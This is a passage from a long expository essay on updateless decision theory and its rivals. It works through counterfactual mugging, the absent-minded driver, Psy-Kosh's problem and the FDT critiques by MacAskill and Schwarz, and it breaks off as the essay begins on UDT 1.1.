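A commenter on Nesov's post invented a character called No-mega, who makes the same prediction as Omega but rewards the agents who would refuse to pay. Suppose the reward is $100. A policy of paying is worth $45 if Omega is running the game, and a policy of refusing is worth $100 if No-mega is, so UDT recommends refusing if the prior makes No-mega more than 45% as likely as Omega. This is true even after the agent meets Omega, because the agent evaluates its policy by the prior and not by what it learned from the meeting. Another commenter replied that somebody who secretly rewards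 payers is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. That seems right for an agent with no particular reason to expect either, but UDT's advice to pay then depends on a judgement about the prior that the usual telling of the story leaves out.

Many philosophers think that an agent who hands over $10 for nothing is simply making a mistake, whatever the prior says about it.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

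The prisoner's dilemma between identical deterministic agents is simpler, because neither player learns anything before moving. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), the world-program amounts to one line:

```
return payoff(agent(), agent())
```

Both calls return the same move, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. A UDT agent therefore cooperates, and so does an EDT agent, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates. A CDT agent defects and gets 1.

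This is why Casper calls the ordinary Newcomb problem equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. If the predictor's model is the second player, taking one box corresponds to cooperating, and the payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 rank in the same order as the dilemma's 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent observes nothing in either game that could make UDT and EDT recommend different choices.

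If the opponent is an approximate copy that matches the agent's move with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m is above 0.75. But the agent needs a way to determine m. Demski and Garrabrant report the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as entirely under its control, and that this control should drop off sharply as the resemblance weakens. They ask how this would work.

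UDT does not recommend cooperating with everyone. A commenter on Dai's post imagines two people who each write an AI program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, where neither program can read the other's code. The commenter assumes that the two people would defect if they played themselves, and so would want their programs to defect. Adding a special exception to an otherwise general decision procedure seems like a poor solution, so the commenter suggests that the program should output what its creator would have entered for this input in a table covering every possible input. Such a program would defect in this game. It would still pay in counterfactual mugging, because a creator who wrote the table before the coin toss would want it to.

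(Copies can also do best by choosing differently from one another, which UDT 1.0 may fail to arrange.)

### The high/low card game

Demski and Garrabrant describe a game that needs no Omega or copying machine. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability q that the card is High, and Alice loses q² dollars. Bob loses q² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − q)² if it is High. If Bob believes the card is High with probability b, his expected loss is (1 − b)q² + b(1 − q)², which is smallest at q = b, so he does best by stating his true belief.

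Alice and Bob play only once. Bob is in another room, so he can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she hides it, she loses something unless Bob is already certain that the card is Low. So if Alice follows CDT or EDT, she shows it. But then Bob can infer that any card she hides is High, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a High card.

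| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only Low | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Under UDT, Alice never shows her card. Hiding a Low card costs her 25 cents but saves her 75 cents in the case where the card is High, which she will never see if she has drawn the Low card. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

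A press officer faces a similar problem. If she denies every false rumour and says "no comment" to the true ones, people will soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. To protect the secrets that matter, she has to refuse to comment on harmless rumours too. She has a reputation to look after, which would be enough to persuade a causal decision theorist to do the same. Alice, however, plays only once, and her policy affects how well she does simply because Bob can work it out.

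UDT can recommend secrecy even if Bob often fails to predict Alice's policy. Suppose that with probability r Bob knows her policy, and that otherwise he says ½ whenever she hides her card. If she shows only Low cards, she loses (1 + 3r)/8 on average, compared with 1/4 if she never shows her card. UDT therefore recommends secrecy if r is greater than 1/3. If Bob had no insight into Alice's policy, UDT would recommend showing a Low card, as CDT and EDT do.

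### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will have to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. As a world-program:

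```
def world():
    if agent("intersection") == "exit":
        return 0
    if agent("intersection") == "exit":
        return 4
    return 1
```

If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. No fixed plan takes him home. But he could toss a coin at each intersection, which would bring him 1.25 on average. If he continues with probability x each time, his expected payoff is

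4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²,

which is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. This is the policy that UDT recommends. A deterministic program can follow it if its input includes fresh random bits at each intersection: it exits on a third of the possible strings and continues on the rest.

A random policy is rarely strictly the best. Piccione and Rubinstein, following an earlier result by Isbell, prove that an agent in a decision problem with chance events gains from randomising as it goes along only if it can reach a situation it cannot tell apart from one earlier in the same run.

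Their puzzle arises once the driver is on the road. Suppose he isn't allowed to randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He wants to change his mind, although he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar. So two plausible principles conflict: that he should keep to a plan that was optimal unless his information or tastes have changed, and that he should maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs.

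Randomising does not remove the conflict. If he follows the best policy, he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so it is natural for him to give a probability α = 0.6 to being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein have him reconsider x with α held at that value:

α(4x − 3x²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3x).

This is highest at x = 1/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both intersections would average only 1, less than if he had kept to his plan.

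Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. A causal version of the calculation supports them. A CDT driver takes as given both his probabilities of being at each intersection and that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan, and no other probability of continuing has this property.

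EDT fares a little worse with the same way of assigning probabilities. If the driver supposes that he would choose the same x at both intersections, α becomes 1/(1 + x), and his expected payoff becomes (8x − 6x²)/(1 + x), which is highest at about x = 0.53. With that x, his trips would bring him 1.28 on average instead of 1.33. The formula gives the wrong x because it counts a trip twice if it passes through both intersections, although he is paid for it only once.

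The driver's value of 0.6 for α depends on how he counts the situations he might be in. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, relates the driver to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug in between so that she forgets the first waking. "Thirders" count every possible waking equally, so they think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3. "Halfers" think she has learned nothing about the coin, so she should still say 1/2. The driver gets 0.6 by counting like a thirder. If he counts like a halfer and gives each complete trip its prior weight, the EDT calculation reduces to 4x − 3x² and he chooses 2/3 after all. This fits Armstrong's observation that an evidential halfer usually makes the same decisions as a causal thirder.

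A UDT driver needs only the probability of each whole trip given his policy, not the probability that he is at the first intersection. Armstrong develops a theory that decides such cases without assigning probabilities to the agent's location, and describes it as UDT applied to "anthropic" problems, where agents reason from the fact of their own existence.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

Psy-Kosh, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a puzzle in which updating seems harmless. In a simplified version, ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. Someone sends them to separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person, picked at random, becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine people do. Each decider learns only that she is one, and must say "yea" or "nay".

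- If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads.
- If every decider says "nay", it gets $700 either way.
- If the deciders disagree, it gets nothing.

If the ten could agree on a policy beforehand, they should choose "nay", which would bring the charity $700. "Yea" would bring it 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550 on average.

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so she updates to a 90% probability of tails. If she assumes that the other deciders will reason as she does, "yea" is now worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and "nay" is still worth $700, so she wants to say "yea". Any decider can make the same calculation, however the coin landed. If they all act on it, the charity gets $150 less on average than if they all said "nay".

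To see where the money goes, we can split her prior into four cases and ask how much "yea" gains over "nay" in each.

| Case | Prior probability | Gain from "yea" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, and she is a decider | 0.45 | +$300 | +$135 |
| Heads, and she is the decider | 0.05 | −$600 | −$30 |
| Tails, and she is left out | 0.05 | +$300 | +$15 |
| Heads, and someone else decides | 0.45 | −$600 | −$270 |

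When she updates, she drops the last two rows, and "yea" looks better. But in the last row somebody else is the decider, who reasons and answers just as she would have. UDT keeps all four rows and recommends "nay".

An EDT agent who regards the others as reasoning like herself says "yea". A CDT agent's answer depends on what she expects the others to say, because she takes their answers as given. If she expects them to say "yea", saying "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" $70. If she expects "nay", saying "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" $10. Ten CDT agents who had agreed on "nay", and trusted each other to remember it, would therefore stick to it even after updating.

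Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle by Yudkowsky about copies of one agent. What amounts to a coin toss determines whether 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones, or 2 in green and 18 in red. If all the copies in green rooms agree to a deal, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. A copy that wakes in a green room and updates to a 90% probability that 18 rooms are green expects the deal to bring the group $5.60, but before the experiment the deal's expected value was −$20. Yudkowsky suspected that the problem came from updating on one's own existence. Psy-Kosh's version suggests otherwise, because it involves only ten ordinary people and a coin toss.

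The lesson is still disputed. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* describes a recent attempt to resolve the puzzle by giving up standard probability theory, and agrees that the situation needn't involve anything anthropic. It presents the failure of the standard methods as a claim others have made, not as an established result. The CDT calculation above is one reason for caution, since updating leads these deciders to the wrong choice only when combined with an assumption about how their choices are linked.

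### When UDT acts as if it had updated

We can find the condition for agreement by splitting the quantity that UDT maximises into the worlds where the agent observes o and the worlds where it doesn't:

E_p(u | π*(o) = a) = P(o) × E_p(u | o, π*(o) = a) + P(not o) × E_p(u | not o, π*(o) = a),

where both probabilities are also conditional on π*(o) = a. An EDT agent maximises the expectation in the first term. If the choice of a changes neither the probability of observing o nor the expected utility in the worlds without o, then the second term is a constant and P(o) is a fixed multiplier, so UDT and EDT rank the actions in the same order. This is a symbolic version of Dai's remark that the agent can ignore any program that never calls it with the current input and doesn't depend on its answer.

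For UDT to agree with CDT as well, everything else in the worlds where o occurs can depend on the agent's answer only through what the action causes. The copy in the prisoner's dilemma violates this requirement, so UDT agrees with EDT rather than CDT there.

Most observations satisfy the condition, at least approximately. If someone looks at a thermometer and puts on a coat, what she would wear on a cold day affects neither the temperature nor what happens on warmer days. But in the following four problems, the payoff depends on what the agent would do after an observation that it may never make. In counterfactual mugging, the answer to "heads" determines the payoff on tails. Alice's response to a Low card determines what Bob believes when she has a High one. A decider's answer matters in worlds where someone else is the decider. With the transparent boxes, the response to a full box changes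 how likely B is to be empty, though not what the agent gets when it is.

The driver's case is different because he is certain to reach an intersection, so conditioning on having reached one changes nothing and the second term disappears. He runs into difficulty only when he tries to assign probabilities to which intersection he is at. Like the player facing a copy, he gives a single answer that takes effect twice.

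When the condition fails, UDT can still recommend the same answer as updating. It recommends a different one only if the effect in the other worlds outweighs the gain in the worlds that fit the observation, each weighted by the prior. With a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, the agent's answer still affects what happens on tails, but the agent refuses to pay.

These recommendations also require the agent to have a prior that covers the other worlds. Alice can foresee both cards, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise, which an agent much smaller than its environment generally can't.

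With the predictor's accuracy at 99% in the first case, and payoffs averaged under the prior, the answers are:

| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, B full | Take both | Take both | Take B only | UDT $990,010; CDT and EDT $11,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | UDT $45; CDT and EDT $0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | UDT and EDT 2; CDT 1 |
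| High/low game, Low card | Show | Show | Hide | UDT −$0.25; CDT and EDT −$0.50 |
| Absent-minded driver, chance of continuing | 2/3 (counting as a thirder) | 0.53 as a thirder, 2/3 as a halfer | 2/3 | 1.33 at 2/3; 1.28 at 0.53 |
| Psy-Kosh's problem, as a decider | Whatever it expects the others to say | "Yea" | "Nay" | UDT $700; EDT $550; CDT either |

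## Whether it is rational to follow a policy at a loss

The UDT agent's $45 in counterfactual mugging is an average over the two ways the coin could land. Once the agent has heard "heads", paying only makes it $10 poorer. A critic can agree that being the kind of agent that pays is profitable and still think that paying is a mistake. Similarly, a man's violent temper may deter people from cheating him, but that doesn't make it reasonable for him to smash up a shop.

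### A bomb and a blackmailer

Philosophers have mostly aimed this objection at functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, counting every place where that function operates. Like a UDT agent, it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees a full transparent box.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that following a policy at a loss violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule he thinks any decision theory should respect. Under this rule, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each action would bring should take the action with the highest utility.

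In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if the predictor expected the agent to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her choices again. According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take Left.

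UDT's recommendation depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, which a commenter on the post noticed was unclear. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so the real bomb must result from the predictor's rare mistake. In that case, the real agent's response to seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so under UDT she should pay the $100.

If the simulation saw a bomb, her response to a bomb almost always determines whether there is one. With a policy of taking Left, she dies in one case in 10²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing, while a policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb costs her almost exactly $100 on average. UDT therefore recommends Left unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴).

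Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, gives a less exotic case in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and he will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to have been.

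UDT also recommends refusing if the blackmailer's prediction is accurate enough. Suppose she threatens only those she expects to pay, she is wrong about one person in a million, and exposure would cost the man $100,000. Under the prior, a policy of refusing costs him 10 cents on average and a policy of paying costs him about $1. But if she were wrong about one person in a hundred, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, and UDT would recommend paying.

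Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises that both sides accept. He also thinks a better way to build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with their copies is to change what they care about. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's payoff as about its own, cooperating yields a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects. A CDT agent with these preferences therefore cooperates. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer. However, changing preferences this way doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, where only Omega gains from the payment if the coin lands heads.

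### Which of the other objections apply to UDT

Several of MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's claim that the agent chooses the output of an algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators are running the same algorithm if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, but different algorithms if it has the same meaning as here. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm is a matter of interpretation, and that FDT therefore has no definite implications.

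He also points out that a predictor may not need the algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would then seem to recommend two-boxing, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept the theory.

These are problems for UDT too, since Dai left open how an agent should work out what follows from its own output. But they have little to do with whether to pay at a loss. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, replied to MacAskill that UDT is already well defined for a single player in an ordinary game tree. The game's description specifies how each payoff depends on the player's strategy, so she doesn't need to ask which physical processes are copies of her. The objection about paying at a loss still applies in such games.

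Another of MacAskill's arguments does not apply to UDT. Suppose someone's prior is that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill says that a theory that judges choices by the prior would have him choose avocado. Demski answers that UDT uses the prior to evaluate ways of responding to information. Even by the prior, choosing hummus if he finds he prefers it is better than choosing avocado regardless.

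Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. According to FDT, he should therefore have children, while a causal decision theorist in his place would stay childless and be happier.

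UDT doesn't automatically agree, because it considers the output of the agent's own program on a particular input, and the father had different memories and presumably cared about his own life rather than his son's. UDT would give the same advice, though, if the father was nearly a copy of the son and the prior doesn't take the son's existence for granted.

### Could both sides be right?

MacAskill suggests a way to keep FDT's attractions without accepting its verdicts on particular acts. The standard for success differs from the method for achieving it. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, but a good player follows rules of thumb such as not bringing out the queen too early. He proposes a "global" version of CDT that evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though the right sort of person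 to be is someone who cooperates.

On this view, UDT ranks policies while CDT and EDT rank acts, so they don't contradict one another. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and mentions that many people have thought the two sides are trying to do different things.

The reconciliation is incomplete because global CDT counts only what a disposition causes. MacAskill says that being a cooperator benefits you if, for example, other people can tell what sort of person you are, or if you will play repeatedly. Those reasons don't apply in a single game against a copy that already exists. In counterfactual mugging, by the time the agent hears of the game, no disposition it could adopt would cause Omega to pay it. Global CDT would favour the disposition to pay only if we evaluated that disposition at an earlier time, and the theory would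 need a reason to choose that time.

An agent that accepts both rankings can say that paying is the wrong act and that it would have been good to be a payer, but when Omega asks for the $10, it still has to pay or refuse. Followers of UDT think it should pay, and they usually mean that paying is rational.

### Plans and resolve

Philosophers debated this long before Dai's post. David Gauthier used an example from Hume in which two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. Both would do better if they helped each other, but once the first farmer has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. If his neighbour foresees this, they both harvest alone. Gauthier proposed "constrained maximization" for such cases in 1986, and Edward McClennen proposed "resolute choice" in 1990. Both theories reject the idea that an agent should always choose what looks best at the time of the decision.

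Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, shows that the farmers' problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an open box. Suppose that help with the harvest is worth $1,000,000 to the first farmer, that returning it would cost him $1,000, and that his neighbour will help with probability 0.9 if the first farmer would reciprocate and 0.1 if he wouldn't. A farmer who would reciprocate can expect $899,100, and one who wouldn't can expect $100,000.

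Gauthier described the farmer as "transparent", meaning that others can see his dispositions. Greene argues that they must instead be able to predict what he will do, since he might change his mind later. This makes such problems more common than stories about Omega suggest. For example, someone who can't face running his usual four laps of the park may offer himself a deal to run only three. If he predicts that he will decide to run the fourth lap after finishing the third, the deal won't motivate him, and he will stay at home.

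An earlier plan might explain why someone should carry out an act that no longer benefits him. According to *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010), decisions about the future seem to have rational authority over later conduct rather than physically forcing it. But the agent in counterfactual mugging has never made a decision about Omega's game, so a theory on which people should keep their resolutions gives it no reason to pay.

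Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, offers a rule that doesn't require a resolution. He was responding to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had defended standard decision theory and described cases in which rational agents predictably bring disaster on themselves. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Taking any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

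Arntzenius and his colleagues said this was no fault in the theory, because an Eve who could bind herself would stop in time. Meacham objects that this only shows what would happen to someone in a different situation. Their excuse would be reasonable if every theory led an unbound Eve to disaster, but some don't. Under his own "cohesive decision theory", agents should act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act, judged by their initial beliefs and preferences. In the notation used here, the agent finds the policy π with the highest expected utility under p and takes the action π prescribes. This is very close to UDT, but it doesn't treat the agent as choosing the output of its algorithm.

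People had already asked Meacham why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the question assumes the theory he is disputing. If the question is what could justify his rule, he replies that it gives intuitively correct advice in cases like Eve's. He admits that it also gives some odd advice. Under his rule, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar should go there, because going and not drinking is the best policy, even if she expects to drink.

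Greene defends a similar rule, which he calls inceptive maximization, with a different kind of argument. He thinks that philosophers usually start from axioms that seem obvious, such as that only the present matters to a decision, and then accept whatever follows. He would rather ask which ways of deciding reliably get people what they value, given their beliefs. He is thus explicitly changing the standard of success. Schwarz could accept every calculation in Greene's farming case and still prefer to judge each choice by what it does for the farmer when he makes it.

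### Who does better, and when is a test fair?

It isn't obvious that following UDT gets an agent more utility, either. Schwarz points out that among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count people who are never blackmailed. He accepts that an engineer might want to count them, but adds that if someone punished all FDT agents, the engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

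A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) replies that this is possible for any theory, because Omega could reward everyone who doesn't follow it and murder everyone who does. Such problems are unfair and are no evidence of how good the theory's recommendations are. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma.

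Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. A causal decision theorist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential decision theorist would count different problems as fair, and EDT would do well on those.

A case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius shows how much the choice of problems matters. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. An EDT agent that hears it will win prefers to win $2 rather than $1, and if it hears it will lose, it prefers to lose $1 rather than $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets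 on the Yankees and gains an average of $7. UDT also recommends betting on the Yankees, because under the prior that policy is worth 70 cents a game.

### Decision-points and decision problems

Demski has since tried to say what a proper test would be. He distinguishes between giving good advice to someone who is already in a situation and designing an agent that will do well when put into one. The adviser needs to consider only what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of the agent's current beliefs and preferences and the actions it can take. At the decision-point in counterfactual mugging, the agent knows that the coin has landed heads and can keep $10 or hand it over. Many decision theorists would call this the whole decision problem.

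A decision procedure is a rule that returns an action for each decision-point. Demski reserves the term "decision problem" for a process, possibly random, that takes any decision procedure and produces a world. The process can call the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but it can't read the procedure's source code. The world-programs in the earlier cases are decision problems in this sense.

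This gives the informal idea of fairness a more definite meaning. If two procedures return the same actions at every decision-point, the process has to treat them alike, so it can't punish an agent merely for believing in UDT. (A later theorem about UDT relies on a formal fairness assumption.)

The definition also lets us check whether an agent's beliefs fit the problem. Let P_d be the probability distribution over worlds when we insert procedure d into the process. The problem is observation-calibrated for d if, whenever it calls d with an observation o, it gives d the beliefs P_d(· | o). The condition doesn't apply if o has probability zero under P_d.

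Demski thinks the smoking lesion problem fails this test. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 80% of smokers have it but only 5% of non-smokers do. If everyone in this world were a causal decision theorist who would enjoy smoking, they would all smoke whether or not they had the lesion, so only 20% of smokers would have it. An agent that knows it follows CDT must therefore either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to agents like itself. The correlation would also disappear if everyone were an evidential decision theorist who abstained. So although we can describe the decision-point, we can't put these agents into the problem without giving them false beliefs.

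Demski regards Transparent Newcomb as well formed. It doesn't have the same defect, even though an agent that takes both boxes will rarely see a full one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent sees a full box in one run out of a hundred, and is then right to believe that the box is full. If the predictor never errs, the agent never sees a full box, so the condition doesn't apply. Demski thinks that a decision procedure usually deserves credit if we can't put it into a particular problem, because a bad outcome that can't arise isn't a reason to avoid the procedure.

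The philosopher David Lewis defended cases like the smoking lesion against a similar complaint. He thought that a decision theory should also be useful for advising someone who is only partly rational and doesn't know how he makes decisions. Demski replies that a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose, and that even an agent with little insight into itself should learn from experience how it tends to behave. He grants that real agents are often badly mistaken about their circumstances, and that a more realistic theory would have to specify when they can learn.

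### Is the coin really heads?

Another way to check the agent's beliefs is what Demski calls subjective-state calibration. It requires the beliefs to be accurate across all calls to the procedure, including those in which Omega is only considering what the agent would do.

This makes a large difference in counterfactual mugging, because the process calls the agent with the observation "heads" however the coin lands. An agent with calibrated beliefs therefore shouldn't be certain that the coin landed heads, and should assign a 50% chance to being part of Omega's prediction. Paying is then worth $45 on average, as it is under UDT, but the agent reaches this answer by updating.

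If agents are in this position, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to them. A reader made a similar point about Schwarz's blackmail case, suggesting that the person facing the threat could be a hypothetical version of the real person. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

Even someone unsure whether she is in a simulation might not want to follow the policy at a loss. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw in the bomb case imagines an agent who cares only about herself, whichever copy she turns out to be. If she is in the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function applies to whole histories of the world and doesn't identify which copy in them is "me".

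Another commenter objected that before she opened her eyes, she would have wanted to bind herself to taking Left. The first commenter agreed, but saw no answer to someone who said that she hadn't bound herself.

A predictor might also be able to work out what the agent would do without running anything that has beliefs. Demski prefers observation calibration partly because it places fewer restrictions on predictors. Under it, Omega can consider how an agent would respond to a full box without having to let the hypothetical agent suspect that it is hypothetical. But he allows that the two conditions may turn out to be equally general.

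### Does the average settle the matter?

If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, then an agent should take one box when it sees the million, and should pay Omega. This conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. A causal decision theorist can agree that the smoking lesion problem is defective and transparent Newcomb isn't, and still say that someone who sees the million should take both boxes. They can accept calibration as a test of which problems are legitimate without agreeing to score an agent by its average over worlds that it knows it isn't in.

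Schwarz proposes instead to compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". By that measure, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a bad result shows that a policy was bad. But unlike the gambler, who has already lost his stake, the agent still has a choice. If the coin lands heads, it can keep the $10, and the critic asks why it shouldn't.

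Demski also concedes that his standard has a drawback, because UDT defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure is best for all of them. Suppose an agent believes only that the coin has landed heads and that Omega wants $10. The best policy is to pay if the coin was fair, but to refuse if it was weighted heavily enough towards heads. The decision-point is the same in both problems, so a procedure that uses only the decision-point must get one of them wrong.

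UDT gets both right only if the agent has a suitable prior. CDT and EDT don't need one, though CDT does need causal information. Demski thinks this requirement is a small burden for agents that have a prior anyway, as Bayesian agents usually do. The burden is greater if an agent may later come to think in terms that its prior didn't include. One remedy would be to store the prior in the agent's current state alongside its updated beliefs.

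### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's other argument starts from what an agent is, rather than from average results. He thinks something is an agent because its parts and actions serve common purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and a heart pumps blood. The parts don't normally fight each other. If a theory recommends that an agent do something now but pay to stop itself from doing it later, following the theory puts the agent in conflict with itself. Demski thinks an agent's decisions belong together and good advice about one shouldn't undermine the others, which is his main reason for rejecting the view that UDT and its rivals answer different questions.

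He suggests that we could test for such conflict by asking whether some other procedure would be better, judged from at least one of the agent's decision points, and worse from none. Eve fails this test because, at every piece of the apple, she would prefer taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping to the policy she actually follows. Two copies that defect against each other also fail, since both would prefer that they both cooperate.

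However, refusing to pay Omega also passes the test. An agent that has seen heads and updated prefers to keep its $10, so it would consider a change to paying worse, even though it would welcome that change if it had seen tails. Paying passes too, because changing to refusal would cost the agent $100 on tails. The principle that an agent shouldn't work against itself therefore rules out some of CDT's failures, but in this form it doesn't require anyone to follow UDT.

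Demski accepts a result of this kind. In his Geometric UDT, the agent is uncertain about what it ought to care about and represents this uncertainty by dividing the possible worlds into groups. It mustn't choose a policy if another would be better for one group and no worse for any of the others. If all the worlds are in a single group, this is ordinary UDT, and paying is worth $45. If heads and tails are in separate groups, paying is worth −$10 in one and $100 in the other, while refusing is worth $0 in both, so the rule permits either paying or refusing.

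An agent may then refuse to pay because it wants money in the actual world, not in a world that is only possible. Its uncertainty about the coin is partly uncertainty about which world it cares about. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details. But if he is right, an agent that keeps its $10 on heads needn't be irrational, and followers of UDT who tell it to pay are assuming something about what it values.

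## How UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once

In counterfactual mugging, the payoff depends only on the agent's answer to "heads". In other problems, the agent has to coordinate its answers to different observations. UDT 1.0 chooses each answer separately, so it can do badly in these problems even by its own standard, expected utility under the prior.

In 2010, Dai noticed a mismatch between UDT 1.0's algorithm and the way he explained it. In his examples, he often described the agent as finding the best overall strategy and then following it, but the algorithm only looks for the best output for the input it has just received. He had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best strategy, because the agent takes account of the logical connections between its instances, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

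### Two numbered copies

Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. It explains the game to both copies and tells each of them its own number. Each must then choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different letters, each gets $10, and if they choose the same letter, neither gets anything. Adding up both copies' winnings, the world-program is:

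```
def world():
    if agent("1") != agent("2"):
        return 20
    return 0
```

The copies can win because they receive different numbers. Deterministic copies with identical inputs would always choose the same letter, but a policy can assign A to "1" and B to "2".

Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent receives the input "1". To evaluate A, it needs to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2), the other copy's choice. Dai considers two possible answers.

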